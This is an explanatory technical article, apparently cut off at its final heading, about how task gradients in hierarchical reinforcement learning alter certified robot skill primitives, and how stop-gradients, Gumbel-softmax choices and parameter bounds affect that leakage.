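# Gradient leakage through differentiable skill selection, and the use of stop-gradients

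## Planners, primitives and the path of a task gradient

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, gradient leakage occurs when training an agent on a task changes its low-level skills. Reinforcement learning improves an agent through trial and reward. A hierarchical agent has two levels of policies, which are rules for choosing what to do, usually implemented as neural networks. The high-level policy, called the planner, selects what to do next, and the low-level policies, called primitives or skills, turn that choice into actions such as motor commands. Engineers can train and test the primitives before adding a planner. But if the task's training signal also reaches the primitives, it can change them, and a limit that held for the tested versions may no longer hold.

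### The two-level agent

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025), an overview of the field, describes the arrangement of planner and primitives as a library of sub-policies and a mechanism that invokes them. A planner with weights ψ receives an observation o and draws a choice z from π_ψ(z | o). A primitive with weights θ then draws an action a from π_θ(a | o, z). Under the most common scheme, "call-and-return", the chosen primitive keeps control until it terminates, and then the planner chooses again. The planner therefore acts rarely, while a primitive acts at every time step.

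The interface between planner and primitive is everything the planner passes to the primitive. It may be an index ("skill 3"), a weight for each skill, a goal to reach, a continuous parameter such as a target speed, or an embedding, which is a learned vector that identifies a skill. The primitives can be separate networks, or a single network that takes z as an extra input and behaves differently for each value.

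### Why keep the primitives fixed

One reason is stability, because the planner learns what each skill is good for, and that knowledge becomes outdated whenever a skill changes. Klissarov and colleagues count this among the main difficulties of hierarchical learning and describe a straightforward remedy, which is to learn the skills, freeze them, and then train a planner over them. Florensa, Duan and Abbeel (2017) did this with a simulated swimming robot in *Stochastic Neural Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. They rewarded the robot for speed in an empty arena, with a bonus for keeping the skills distinguishable, and then froze the skills. For each maze or ball-collecting task, they trained a new planner that picked a skill and ran it for a fixed number of steps.

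Assurance is the more important reason when a robot can do harm. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *VASO* that large pretrained models have made robot skills easy to create but not easy to trust. A successful run does not show that a skill will obey a safety rule in untested conditions, and one of their examples is a quadcopter that slightly exceeds its permitted velocity. Their skills are written contracts generated by a language model, unlike the neural primitives discussed above, but the same difficulty applies to both. Even with the best skill they obtained from execution feedback alone, more than 5% of plans violated the formal specification.

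Other designs build the limits in from the start. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives each agent safety constraints that it must satisfy while a skill runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that engineers measure a skill's success separately, because a planner can learn strange compensating behaviour that hides a faulty skill. Whatever these methods establish applies to only one version of a skill, so it no longer describes what the robot runs if training later alters the skill.

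The argument for letting the task gradient alter the skills is that it can improve performance. In *Sub-policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Florensa and colleagues (2019) took six skills trained to move a robot as far as possible and used them in a task where it gathered apples and avoided bombs, with a penalty on its velocity. Training the planner and skills together gave a higher final score than training a planner over fixed skills, although both learned at the same rate at first. The velocity penalty pushed the fast skills towards caution, which is reassuring, but a task that rewarded speed could push the same weights the other way.

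Adapting the whole hierarchy is not always best, even for performance. *On the benefits of pixel-based hierarchical policies for task generalization* (2024) reported that, for a simulated quadruped in a new maze, tuning only the planner and the world model (a learned simulator of the environment) converged faster than tuning the whole hierarchy. The robot could already walk, and the new maze did not require it to relearn walking.

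Joint training is still used. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) train simulated ants, robot arms and humanoids to compete in simple games. Their planner chooses among five or six skills every ten steps. The low-level policy's reward is the game reward plus a term that keeps the skills distinct, so winning shapes the skills directly. They intend this, because they aim to discover skills and have no tested library to protect. The disagreement over whether low-level policies should receive the task reward at all goes back at least to 1993, when Dayan and Hinton argued that they should not. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016) took the opposite approach and trained the skill policies, their stopping rules and the choice among them as parts of one actor. Klissarov and colleagues note that nobody has yet examined the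 trade-offs thoroughly.

### The chain rule and a two-speed example

A computation graph can show how a task changes a primitive. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) describes a graph with input nodes (including the weights), nodes that compute a fixed function of their inputs, and nodes that draw a random value. Arrows run forward from the weights to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Backpropagation starts at the loss and follows the arrows backward, using the chain rule to multiply the local derivatives along the way. If a weight affects the loss by several routes, their contributions add up, so gradients still flow through the other routes when one is blocked.

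Take a library of two primitives with one weight each. The slow one outputs a speed of θ1 = 1 and the fast one a speed of θ2 = 2. An engineer has certified that the library never exceeds 2. The planner selects a primitive, the robot moves at the resulting speed v, and the task loss is

L = ½(v − 4)²

which is smallest at a speed of 4. Training uses gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, so each step subtracts from a weight 0.1 times the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight.

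Suppose the planner has selected the fast primitive. Then v = θ2 = 2 and the loss is 2. The derivative of the loss with respect to v is v − 4 = −2, and the derivative of v with respect to θ2 is 1. The chain rule multiplies them:

dL/dθ2 = (dL/dv) × (dv/dθ2) = −2 × 1 = −2

θ2 ← 2 − 0.1 × (−2) = 2.2

After one step, the library exceeds its limit. The slow primitive did not contribute to v, so its gradient is zero and it stays at 1. If the planner keeps selecting the fast primitive, θ2 equals 4 − 2 × 0.9ⁿ after n steps and approaches 4, twice the certified maximum.

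The optimizer worked correctly. The certificate does not appear in the loss, so the gradient contains no information about it. If the designer had trained only the planner, the best it could have learned was to pick the fast primitive every time. That would have reduced the loss from 4.5, its value at speed 1, to 2. The speed limit accounts for the remaining loss in this task.

### Pathwise and score-function gradients

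The calculation above followed a derivative through the action itself, from loss to speed to weight. This is a pathwise gradient. It needs a differentiable route from the action to the loss, and a real robot's surroundings do not supply one: nobody can differentiate a floor. Reinforcement learning can substitute a learned value function Q, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from taking action a in state s. The gradient for the policy is then

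∇_θ J ≈ E[ ∇_a Q(s, a) · ∇_θ a ]

where J is the expected reward, E is an average over experience, and a is a differentiable function of θ and, possibly, some random noise.

A score-function gradient takes another route. It leaves the action alone and asks how the policy's weights affect the probability of having chosen it:

∇_θ J = E[ Q(s, a) · ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s) ]

The derivative of the log-probability is called the "score". Weighting it by reward makes high-reward actions more likely and low-reward actions less likely. Q can be a measured return in this case, since the formula doesn't use its derivative. As Schulman and colleagues point out, the method therefore works with discontinuous rewards and discrete choices, where the pathwise formula fails. In *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*, Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues (2025) note that REINFORCE and PPO, both standard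 training algorithms, use scores and get noisy estimates as a result, while pathwise methods are steadier but only as good as their value function.

Both kinds of gradient reach a primitive's weights. This is easy to miss with the score function because the calculation holds the sampled action fixed, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains. But the action's log-probability still depends on θ, and the gradient flows through that term.

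For the two-speed library, the score-function method gives the same gradient as the pathwise method without differentiating the loss with respect to the speed. Suppose the trainer adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the fast primitive's speed during training and removes it afterwards. The score of a sampled speed v is then (v − θ2)/0.01. A sample of 2.1 has a loss of 1.805 and a score of 10, so their product is 18.05. A sample of 1.9 has a loss of 2.205 and a score of −10, so the product is −22.05. The two products average −2, and a step along this gradient again moves θ2 to 2.2. The pathwise estimates for the same samples are −1.9 and −2.1, which shows that the pathwise method can be much less noisy.

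For a two-level agent, Li and colleagues worked out where the score goes. If the skills differ enough from one another, the log-probability of a whole episode τ splits into two sums:

∇ log P(τ) ≈ Σ ∇ log π_ψ(z | s) + Σ ∇ log π_θ(a | s, z)

The left-hand sum covers the planner's choices, and the right-hand sum covers the primitives' actions. In the paper's experiments, the approximation was close to the exact gradient in direction, with cosine similarities between 0.94 and 0.98 (1 means the same direction). When the levels share no weights, dropping the right-hand sum trains only the planner, whereas if the sum is kept, the task gradient also updates the primitives.

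A random draw between planner and primitive does not protect the primitive. Schulman and colleagues describe a sampled node as blocking the pathwise route, but it blocks only the route to whatever lies upstream of the draw, which here is the planner, and the primitive sits downstream. *Choreographer* (2022) trained its planner over discrete skill codes with policy gradients and could also backpropagate into the pretrained skill policies during fine-tuning, which improved performance further. In *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) instead trained a planner with Gumbel-softmax, a differentiable approximation to drawing one item from a list, while keeping the low-level policy frozen. A differentiable choice lets the gradient pass through it, but whether the primitive changes depends on which weights the designer lets the optimizer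 update.

### What a primitive's behaviour depends on

In the example a primitive was a single number. A realistic one computes its action from several things at once:

a = π_θ(f, e, c)

Its behaviour depends on four items, and training can move any of them:

- its weights θ, as in the step from 2 to 2.2;
- the features f that it reads, which often come from an encoder, a network that condenses camera images or other observations, and which the planner may read too;
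- the embedding e that names it, if the skills share a network;
- the parameters c that it is given, such as a speed or a target position.

Training a skill's embedding can change the skill even if none of the primitive's stored weights change. Florensa and colleagues fed the skill's code into a shared network in two ways. Appending the code to the observation amounts to changing the bias terms (the constant offsets) of the network's first layer for each skill. Multiplying it with the observation amounts to changing all of that layer's weights. In a network of this kind, moving a trained embedding therefore has much the same effect as editing the first layer.

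A skill's behaviour can change substantially while its weights stay fixed. *Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem* (Mattes, Abdeldayem and colleagues, 2026) starts from a skill that can place one cube and never updates it. A second policy, trained on the reward for arranging many cubes, rescales and shifts every number the skill reads and every action it outputs. After training on at most nine cubes, the system handled scenes of up to thirty on one of the robots. Without these edits, and with the choice of cube scripted, the same skill completed no episodes with three cubes. The edits also produced behaviour the skill had never learned, such as releasing a cube on top of a stack. This was the purpose of the work, and it is useful for getting more from an old skill, but it also means that a certificate of fixed weights does not guarantee fixed behaviour. If an edit multiplies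 the fast primitive's output by 1.1, the speed becomes 2.2 while θ2 stays at exactly 2.

A task gradient is the derivative of the task loss, or of the negative expected task reward, with respect to any parameter. Leakage occurs when a task gradient changes anything that a primitive's behaviour depends on. An interface is sealed if no task gradient changes a primitive through it, though the planner may still choose among the primitives and set their inputs. Sealing therefore preserves a primitive's certificate only for the inputs that the original test covered.

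A stop-gradient, written sg(x), returns x unchanged, but the program treats it as a constant when taking derivatives. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) describes it as a function that behaves like the identity and has zero gradient everywhere. In the example, replacing v with sg(v) in the loss leaves the loss at 2 and makes the gradient for θ2 zero. In a larger network, which parameters a stop-gradient shields from the gradient depends on where it is placed.

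Freezing a module excludes its parameters from updates, but derivatives may still pass through the module to its inputs. When a primitive is frozen, θ2 therefore stays at 2 while the task gradient reaches the embedding, the encoder or the planner that feeds the primitive.

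## Discrete skill choice: Gumbel-softmax and straight-through gradients

The two-speed example took the planner's selection as given, but the planner also has to learn which primitive to select. The simplest rule is to pick the primitive with the highest score, but backpropagation can't train the planner through this rule. A small change in the scores usually leaves the selection unchanged, so the robot's speed stays the same and the derivative is zero. At the point where the selection switches, the derivative does not exist. Score-function methods avoid this problem by adjusting the probability of each choice. Gumbel-softmax and the straight-through estimator replace the hard choice with a smooth one, either throughout training or only while computing derivatives, so the planner can learn by ordinary backpropagation. The same backward pass also reaches the primitives, and the form of the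 choice determines which of them it changes.

### From logits to a choice

The planner outputs one number l_k, called a logit, for each primitive k. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(l_k) / Σ_j exp(l_j)

To draw a primitive with these probabilities, a program can add random noise to each logit and take the largest sum. The noise has to follow a Gumbel distribution, which the program obtains from a uniform random number u_k between 0 and 1:

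g_k = −log(−log u_k)

choice = the k with the largest l_k + g_k

This is the Gumbel-max trick, and it reproduces the softmax probabilities exactly. It also moves all the randomness into g, which does not depend on the planner's weights, so only the step of taking the largest sum still blocks the derivative. Gumbel-softmax replaces that step with a second softmax, which has a temperature τ:

y_k = exp((l_k + g_k)/τ) / Σ_j exp((l_j + g_j)/τ)

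The results are positive weights that add up to 1. At a low temperature nearly all the weight goes to the largest sum, and at a high temperature the weights are almost equal.

Suppose the planner gives the slow primitive a logit of 0 and the fast one a logit of 0.1, which makes their probabilities 0.475 and 0.525. Uniform draws of 0.5 and 0.6 produce Gumbel noise of 0.37 and 0.67, and adding the noise to the logits gives 0.37 and 0.77. At a temperature of 1, the soft weights are (0.4, 0.6), and the hard choice is the fast primitive.

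The soft version of the method uses y itself to combine the primitives. The straight-through version uses the hard choice, written as a vector h = (0, 1), in the forward pass and the derivative of y in the backward pass. A program can do both in one line:

s = h + y − sg(y)

The last two terms cancel, so s has the value h. The stop-gradient makes sg(y) a constant, and h has no usable derivative, so the derivative of s is the derivative of y. *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives pseudocode of this form. The stop-gradient here helps the task gradient reach the planner, rather than shielding anything from it.

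### Which primitives receive the gradient

With soft weights, the robot's speed is a weighted sum:

v = Σ_k y_k θ_k

Write e for the output error, the derivative of the loss with respect to v, which is v − 4 in the example. The sum contains the product of y_k and θ_k, so the derivative for each factor is the error times the other factor:

dL/dθ_k = e · y_k

dL/dy_k = e · θ_k

The first line is the gradient for primitive k. The second has to pass back through the softmax before it reaches the planner's logits. The softmax Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every weight with respect to every logit, has the entries

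∂y_k/∂l_j = y_k (δ_kj − y_j) / τ

where δ_kj is 1 if k and j are the same and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the two and adding over k gives

dL/dl_j = e · y_j · (θ_j − Σ_k y_k θ_k) / τ

The bracket compares primitive j with the blend. When the robot is too slow, e is negative, so gradient descent raises the logit of any primitive faster than the blend and lowers the logit of any slower one.

With the soft weights (0.4, 0.6), the speed is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6 and the error is −2.4. The primitives receive gradients of −0.96 and −1.44, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves both of them, to 1.096 and 2.144. The fast primitive now exceeds the certified limit of 2. The logit gradients are 0.576 and −0.576, so the planner also shifts towards the fast primitive.

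Under straight-through selection, the robot runs only the fast primitive, so the speed is 2 and the error is −2. The forward-pass weights are (0, 1), so the primitives receive gradients of 0 and −2, as in the earlier calculation with a fixed choice. The planner still learns from the soft weights, with logit gradients of −2 × 0.4 × (1 − 1.6) = 0.48 and −2 × 0.6 × (2 − 1.6) = −0.48.

That result depends on where the programmer applies the straight-through step. In the line above, it wraps the weights. It could instead wrap the finished output:

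v = v_hard + v_soft − sg(v_soft)

The robot still runs at 2, but the whole backward pass now goes through the blend, so each primitive receives the error times its soft weight.

| Form of choice | Speed | Gradients for (θ1, θ2) | Primitives after one step | Logit gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft mixing | 1.6 | (−0.96, −1.44) | (1.096, 2.144) | (0.576, −0.576) |
| Straight-through on the weights | 2 | (0, −2) | (1, 2.2) | (0.48, −0.48) |
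| Straight-through on the output | 2 | (−0.8, −1.2) | (1.08, 2.12) | (0.48, −0.48) |

In the last row, training changes the slow primitive although the robot never ran it, an effect some designers want. Kirsch, Sgadari and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Hybrid-Action Neural Feedback Control for District Heating Networks*, combine the settings of several operating modes in a sum of the same form. They describe the relaxed weights as spreading the gradient over all the candidate settings, which gives every mode a learning signal even though the plant executes only one. In an already tested library, the same property means that training can change skills that don't appear in the log of skills that ran.

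Wrapping the weights does not protect the slow primitive for long either, because hard selection leaves a primitive unchanged only if the planner never selects it. With probabilities of 0.475 and 0.525, the planner selects the slow primitive in nearly half of the draws. When it does, the speed is 1, the error is −3, and one step moves θ1 from 1 to 1.3. Averaged over the draws, the gradient is 0.475 × (−3) = −1.43 for the slow primitive and 0.525 × (−2) = −1.05 for the fast one. The slow primitive changes faster at first because its speed is further from the one that minimizes the loss.

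### Blends that nobody tested

Soft mixing has a second problem, which would remain even if the primitives stayed fixed, because a blend of safe actions can be unsafe. The robot in the example moved at 1.6, a speed that neither primitive produces. That blend is harmless, since an average of speeds below 2 is also below 2. But if one primitive steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, an equal blend drives straight into it, although each primitive passed its own test.

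The heating network studied by Kirsch and colleagues has a similar gap between its permitted settings. A two-way pump charges or discharges a heat store. It can be idle or run in either direction above a minimum flow, but blending "idle" with "charge slowly" would give a flow below that minimum. They use the straight-through version so that the equipment could carry out every action simulated during training.

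Another problem arises when engineers train with soft weights and then deploy a hard choice, because the primitives have learned to work as a mixture. Suppose the weights in the example stay at (0.4, 0.6) while training moves only the primitives. Gradient descent stops when the blend reaches a speed of 4, with the slow primitive at about 2.85 and the fast one at about 4.77. If the planner then selects only the fast primitive, the robot runs at 4.77, which exceeds both the certified limit and the speed the task called for.

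Lowering the temperature reduces the mixing without removing it. In *The Concrete Distribution*, Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016) proved that for n options, the density of the soft weights is log-convex when the temperature is at or below 1/(n − 1), so it cannot peak at a blend that gives every option some weight. For a library of six skills, this threshold is 0.2, above which the most likely weights can be a mixture.

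### The original papers

The straight-through estimator, the older of the two methods, backpropagates through a hard threshold as if it were the identity function. In *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) credit the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. They note that the gradient estimate is biased, and that its sign is guaranteed to be correct only for a single layer of threshold units.

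The test resembled a planner with a skill library. A small gating network switched 2,000 "expert" units on and off, with about 10% active at a time, while the whole system learned to classify handwritten digits. The straight-through version had the lowest test error of the seven variants, at 1.39%, compared with 1.60% for the best network without random gating. The experts started untrained, so the gates and experts were deliberately trained together on the same loss.

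Two independent papers introduced Gumbel-softmax in 2016. Maddison and colleagues called it the Concrete distribution, a name some papers still use. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) introduced the straight-through variant for cases that require discrete values, such as discrete actions in reinforcement learning. Maddison and colleagues showed that rounding a soft sample to its largest entry recovers the original probabilities at any temperature, so the hard choice in the straight-through variant is a true sample from the planner's distribution.

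Making the choice hard increased the loss in their experiment. They trained a network to compress images of digits into 20 variables with ten possible values each, then reconstruct the images. The loss (lower is better) was 101.5 with soft weights, 107.8 with the straight-through variant, 110.6 with the score-function method, and 110.9 with the older straight-through estimator, which has no Gumbel noise. Soft mixing trained best in this setting, where blending codes could do no harm.

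Straight-through Gumbel-softmax also appealed to researchers because it trained quickly. *Learning to Compose Task-Specific Tree Structures* (Choi, Yoo and Lee, 2018) used it in a language model that chooses the order in which to merge the words of a sentence. The model reached 82.6% accuracy on a reasoning test after 0.6 hours of training. An earlier model of similar size, trained with a score-function method, had reached 80.5% after 72 to 96 hours. Choi and colleagues took the longer times from the earlier paper, so differences in hardware may account for part of the gap. Researchers have since used straight-through gradients in other discrete parts of neural networks, including learned codebooks.

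### Temperature, bias and variance

An estimator is biased if its average differs from the true gradient, and it has high variance if its estimates scatter widely around their average. Lowering the temperature in Gumbel-softmax reduces bias but increases variance.

In the draw used above, a temperature of 10 gives weights of (0.49, 0.51) and a speed of 1.51. Training at that temperature optimizes a robot that always blends its skills about equally, so the result is a poor guide to how a robot that picks one skill would behave. A lower temperature reduces the bias. At 0.1, the weights are (0.017, 0.983) and the speed is 1.98, very close to what the hard choice would produce.

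Lowering the temperature raises the variance of the gradient because the Jacobian is divided by τ. If the two noisy logits tie, the gradient for the fast primitive's logit is −0.625 at a temperature of 1 and −6.25 at a temperature of 0.1. If the fast primitive leads by 1, the gradient is −0.45 at a temperature of 1 and −0.0009 at 0.1. At a low temperature, most draws therefore barely change the planner, while an occasional near-tie changes it a lot. Jang and colleagues recommended annealing, which means starting at a high temperature and gradually lowering it. In one experiment they lowered it to 0.5.

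With soft mixing, the temperature determines how much of the gradient each primitive receives. The weights add up to 1, so the primitives' gradients always add up to the output error, which is nonzero at any temperature while the robot misses its target speed. In the example draw, the gradients are (−1.22, −1.27) at a temperature of 10 and (−0.03, −1.98) at 0.1. An annealed run would therefore change the whole library fairly evenly at first and mostly the selected skills later.

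The straight-through version has its own bias, because it evaluates the loss at one set of weights and differentiates at another. According to *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), a paper on image generation, this bias is proportional to the gap between the hard value used in the forward pass and the soft value used in the backward pass, and it persists even when the logits strongly favour one option.

"Straight-through" refers to more than one formula, which complicates comparisons. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes a crude version, which replaces the derivative of the hard step with a constant, from one derived as a linear approximation for random binary units. Liu and colleagues analysed the version that draws a hard choice and differentiates the ordinary softmax, without Gumbel noise, and proved that its average gradient estimate is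 a first-order approximation to the true gradient.

In the two-speed library, switching from the slow primitive to the fast one lowers the loss from 4.5 to 2, a drop of 2.5. The estimator is first-order, meaning that it extrapolates linearly from the slope of the loss at the speed the robot ran, without evaluating the other primitive. The slope at the slow speed is −3, so the predicted drop is 3. At the fast speed, the predicted drop is 2. If the planner picks the fast primitive 90% of the time, the average prediction is 2.1, which is 16% too small.

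Their improved estimator, ReinMax, in effect averages the slopes at both ends. That gives 2.5, which is exactly right here because the loss is quadratic. On the digit-compression task, the final training loss, averaged over six settings, was 116.7 for plain straight-through, 105.2 for the Gumbel version and 103.2 for ReinMax. They also found that the Gumbel version works best at temperatures of 1 or below, while the plain version and ReinMax work best at 1 or above. In the plain version, temperature only smooths the estimates and does not reduce their bias.

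ReinMax is more accurate than plain straight-through, but its gradients are noisier. Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, measured a standard deviation of 7.4 for ReinMax's gradients, against 2.7 for straight-through. They built two variants with lower variance, which beat earlier estimators in most of their settings. The variant with the lowest variance did best when each variable had 16 or 64 possible values. They suggest that noisy estimators with little bias suit small, simple problems, while steadier, more biased estimators suit large problems. A planner with five or six skills has few options per choice but makes many choices in a row, so it is hard to say which kind of estimator would suit it better.

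All of this work concerns the planner's gradient. The primitives act after the random choice, and Maddison and colleagues point out that parameters in that position have an ordinary gradient, averaged over samples, which needs no special estimator. When the robot runs a hard choice and the straight-through step applies only to the weights, backpropagation computes the primitives' gradient from the action the robot took, with no bias from the relaxation. A better estimator will therefore improve the planner's choices but will not change the leakage.

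### Control and routing since 2025

Recent control systems mostly keep the choice hard in the forward pass. In *Categorical Policies*, Islam and Huber (2025) trained simulated robots with a policy that first picks a discrete behaviour mode and then produces an action from it. They compared plain straight-through with the hard form of Gumbel-softmax on six tasks, with five random seeds each. Both generally matched or beat a standard policy without modes, and plain straight-through was steadier and performed better than Gumbel-softmax on all six tasks. Islam and Huber suspect that the added Gumbel noise makes the gradients more variable. However, they fixed the temperature at 2.0, above the range that Liu and his co-authors found best for the Gumbel version, so a lower temperature might have narrowed the gap.

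The number and arrangement of modes mattered more. The agent learned well with eight variables of eight values each, but learned nothing useful with a single 64-value variable on the two tasks used to test it. In all these runs, the network that picks the mode and the network that turns it into an action maximize the same predicted reward. What a mode means therefore depends on how the second network currently uses it, and can change after every update.

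The heating controller is the most detailed recent example from engineering. In a simulation of a real network in Italy, it cut operating costs by 30% compared with an industrial rule-based controller. When trained with Gumbel noise, the controller had about the same operating costs as one trained with a noise-free straight-through method, but it switched equipment on and off about ten times less often. Kirsch and colleagues attribute this to wider margins between options. Under noise, a planner does better if its preferred option scores well above the others, which also makes small disturbances after deployment less likely to change its choice.

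Their design also limits what a leaked gradient can do. Each mode's setting passes through a function that squeezes any number into the permitted range:

u = u_min + (u_max − u_min) · σ(w)

where σ is the sigmoid function, whose output always lies between 0 and 1. Training can move w as far as it likes and u stays within its bounds. If the fast primitive computed its speed as 2σ(w), the task gradient would push it towards 2 and never beyond. This protects any limit that an engineer can write as a range on the output. It does not preserve the rest of the primitive's behaviour, such as when it slows down, which may be what the original tests examined.

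Routing networks, which send each input to one of several sub-networks, also have to choose between soft and hard selection. Huang (2026), in *Neural Bayesian Sequential Routing*, sends each input along a single hard path but gives the routers a soft gradient, so the program can skip the branches it did not take. Skipping is not always possible during training. In the two-speed formula, the planner's gradient contains e · θ_k for every k, so the program needs the slow primitive's output even when the robot runs only the fast one. ReinMax also needs every branch to be active, and Liu and colleagues point to another of their methods for routing that activates only some branches. *SecureRouter* (2026) routes between whole models, selecting one from a pool for each encrypted query by weighing accuracy against cost.

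Further training can invalidate a performance guarantee, so testing should come after training. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) extract a small controller from a trained neural policy. They use soft Gumbel-softmax outputs while fitting the controller and a one-hot choice in the finished version. They then compute the finished controller's performance exactly with a model checker, a program that analyses every reachable state, so the guarantee applies to the hard controller they deploy.

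A designer can also choose which terms of a loss update the skills. *Abstracting Robot Manipulation Skills via Mixture-of-Experts Diffusion Policies* (2026) describes a robot policy in which learned gates weight a set of basic skills. The training loss includes a term that keeps the gates from switching too often and another that trains a router for deployment, but only the term for reproducing the actions updates the skills.

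## Continuous skill parameters and latent skill codes

Many planners send a primitive a number or a vector, either alongside a choice of skill or in place of one. This input, z, may be a skill parameter with a physical meaning, such as the power of a kick, or a latent skill code, a vector whose meaning the networks learn during training. A small change in z usually makes a small change in the action, so ordinary backpropagation can train the planner without Gumbel noise or a straight-through step. For the same reason, training can push the planner toward whatever inputs lower the loss, including ones nobody tested, while the primitive's weights stay fixed.

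### The gradient at a frozen primitive's input

If a primitive computes an action a from z, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂z = (∂L/∂a)(∂a/∂z)

The first factor comes from the loss or, on a real robot, from a learned value function. The second factor is the primitive's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of the action with respect to z. Multiplying their product by ∂z/∂ψ gives the gradient for the planner's weights ψ. Freezing the primitive does not block this gradient.

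Suppose an engineer freezes the fast primitive and gives it a speed setting, so that v = 2z. The engineer tests it for z between 0 and 1 and certifies that it never exceeds a speed of 2. The task loss is still ½(v − 4)². Starting from z = 1, one step with a learning rate of 0.1 gives

dL/dz = (2 − 4) × 2 = −4

z ← 1 − 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4

The robot now moves at 2.8. After n steps its speed is 4 − 2 × 0.6ⁿ, which approaches 4 faster than when training changed the weight itself (4 − 2 × 0.9ⁿ).

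The interface is still sealed, but the certificate covered only values of z up to 1. Clipping z to the tested range returns z to 1 and the speed to 2.

How much the planner can change a primitive's actions through the latent input z depends on the Jacobian of those actions with respect to z. *AWLS* (2026), which steers a frozen robot policy through z, has little effect when this Jacobian is small. The Jacobian can shrink late in training, after task performance has levelled off. *AWLS* therefore scores saved versions of the policy on how strongly their actions respond to small changes in z, as well as on how closely they reproduce held-out demonstrations. An engineer who wants to protect a tested limit might prefer a less responsive version, because the same error in z would move the robot less.

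### Keeping a parameter within its range

Hausknecht and Stone (2015) ran into this problem in simulated soccer, as described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Action Space*. Their player chose among four actions (dash, turn, tackle and kick), and the same network output six parameters for these actions, including powers between 0 and 100. Without enforced bounds, parameters routinely passed their limits after a few hundred updates and then kept growing to very large values, because the gradient from a value network continued to push them up even when they were already too large.

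They compared three remedies, training two agents with each. Zeroing removes any gradient that would push a parameter further past a limit. With zeroing, dash power still reached 120, and they suspect that updates meant for other parameters moved this one too. Squashing passes each parameter through a bounded function, as the heating controller did. The parameters stayed in range but stuck at the extremes, and the agents repeated one action with the same settings.

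Only the third remedy, inverting gradients, produced agents that reliably reached the ball and scored. It multiplies the gradient for a parameter p by

(p_max − p) / (p_max − p_min) if the update would raise p

(p − p_min) / (p_max − p_min) if the update would lower p

The update shrinks as the parameter nears a limit and reverses if the parameter passes it. In the two-speed example, a plain step from z = 0.5 overshoots to 1.1, while an inverted step stops at 0.8. If z were already at 1.1, the factor would be −0.1 and the next step would move z back to about 1.06. Dash power in the soccer agents reached 98.8. Hausknecht and Stone trained five more agents this way, and all seven learned to score on an empty goal. Three scored more reliably than the program that won the 2012 RoboCup simulation league.

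The difference between squashing and inverting matters most when the planner has to move z away from a limit. Suppose z has reached 0.993 and the engineer lowers the target speed from 4 to 1. With inverted gradients, one step brings z down to 0.80. If z is instead the sigmoid of a number w, then w is about 5, where the sigmoid is almost flat, so one step lowers w by only 0.0013 and z barely changes.

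A hard clip in the forward pass has a similar drawback. It caps the speed at 2 whatever the planner outputs, but its derivative is zero outside the range, so a planner whose output has drifted to 1.4 receives no gradient to bring it back. Inverted gradients, however, only influence what the planner learns to output, so it makes sense to also clip what reaches the primitive, with the clip applied after the gradient calculation.

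Penalties are weaker. Suppose the designer adds (λ/2)(z − 1)² to the loss whenever z exceeds 1. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives

z = (8 + λ) / (4 + λ)

Training settles at z = 1.5 and a speed of 3 with λ = 4, and at z = 1.1 and a speed of 2.2 with λ = 36. No finite λ restores the limit in this task, because the planner always gains by going slightly over it. A penalty can still be useful when nobody knows exactly where the safe range ends, as is usually the case with latent codes.

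### Stray gradients from a shared value network

When each skill has its own parameter, the task gradient for one skill can also change the setting of another. Bester, James and Konidaris (2019), in *Multi-Pass Q-Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning with Parameterised Action Spaces*, traced this fault in P-DQN, an algorithm from 2018. P-DQN has one network that proposes a parameter x_k for every skill k, and a value network that estimates the reward Q_k from running each skill. Training raises the sum of the estimates, so the gradient for skill j's parameter is

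Σ_k ∂Q_k/∂x_j

Only the term with k = j should matter, since the power of a kick has no effect on a turn. But P-DQN feeds all the parameters into the value network together, so the other terms are generally not zero. P-DQN trains Q_k only on data from when the agent ran skill k, and for k ≠ j this data contains no information about how x_j should change. Bester and colleagues call these nonzero terms "false gradients".

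Suppose the network's weights happen to make its estimate for the slow primitive rise by 0.3 for every unit increase in the fast primitive's setting. With a learning rate of 0.1, this term alone would raise the fast primitive's setting by 0.03 at every step, even if the robot only ran the slow primitive.

The planner's choice of skill also gets worse. In one test environment, an agent could run, hop or leap between platforms, and leaping from a certain spot made it fall to its death. Changing only the leap parameter altered the predicted values of all three actions, and early in training this could make the agent choose a worse action.

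The remedy is to evaluate the value network once per skill, with the other skills' parameters set to zero, and keep only that skill's estimate from each pass. The passes can run as one batch and need no extra weights. Over 30 training runs per method, this raised the chance of scoring against a goalkeeper from 70% to 79%. On the two other tasks, the gain was smaller than the variation between runs. Separate value networks for each skill also remove the false gradients, but they did worse than the multi-pass version on all three tasks, probably because they no longer shared what they had learned about the state.

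With the stray terms gone, each skill's parameter receives a gradient only from that skill's estimated value. That gradient can still push the parameter out of range, so the multi-pass method still needs a bound.

### The range of a latent code

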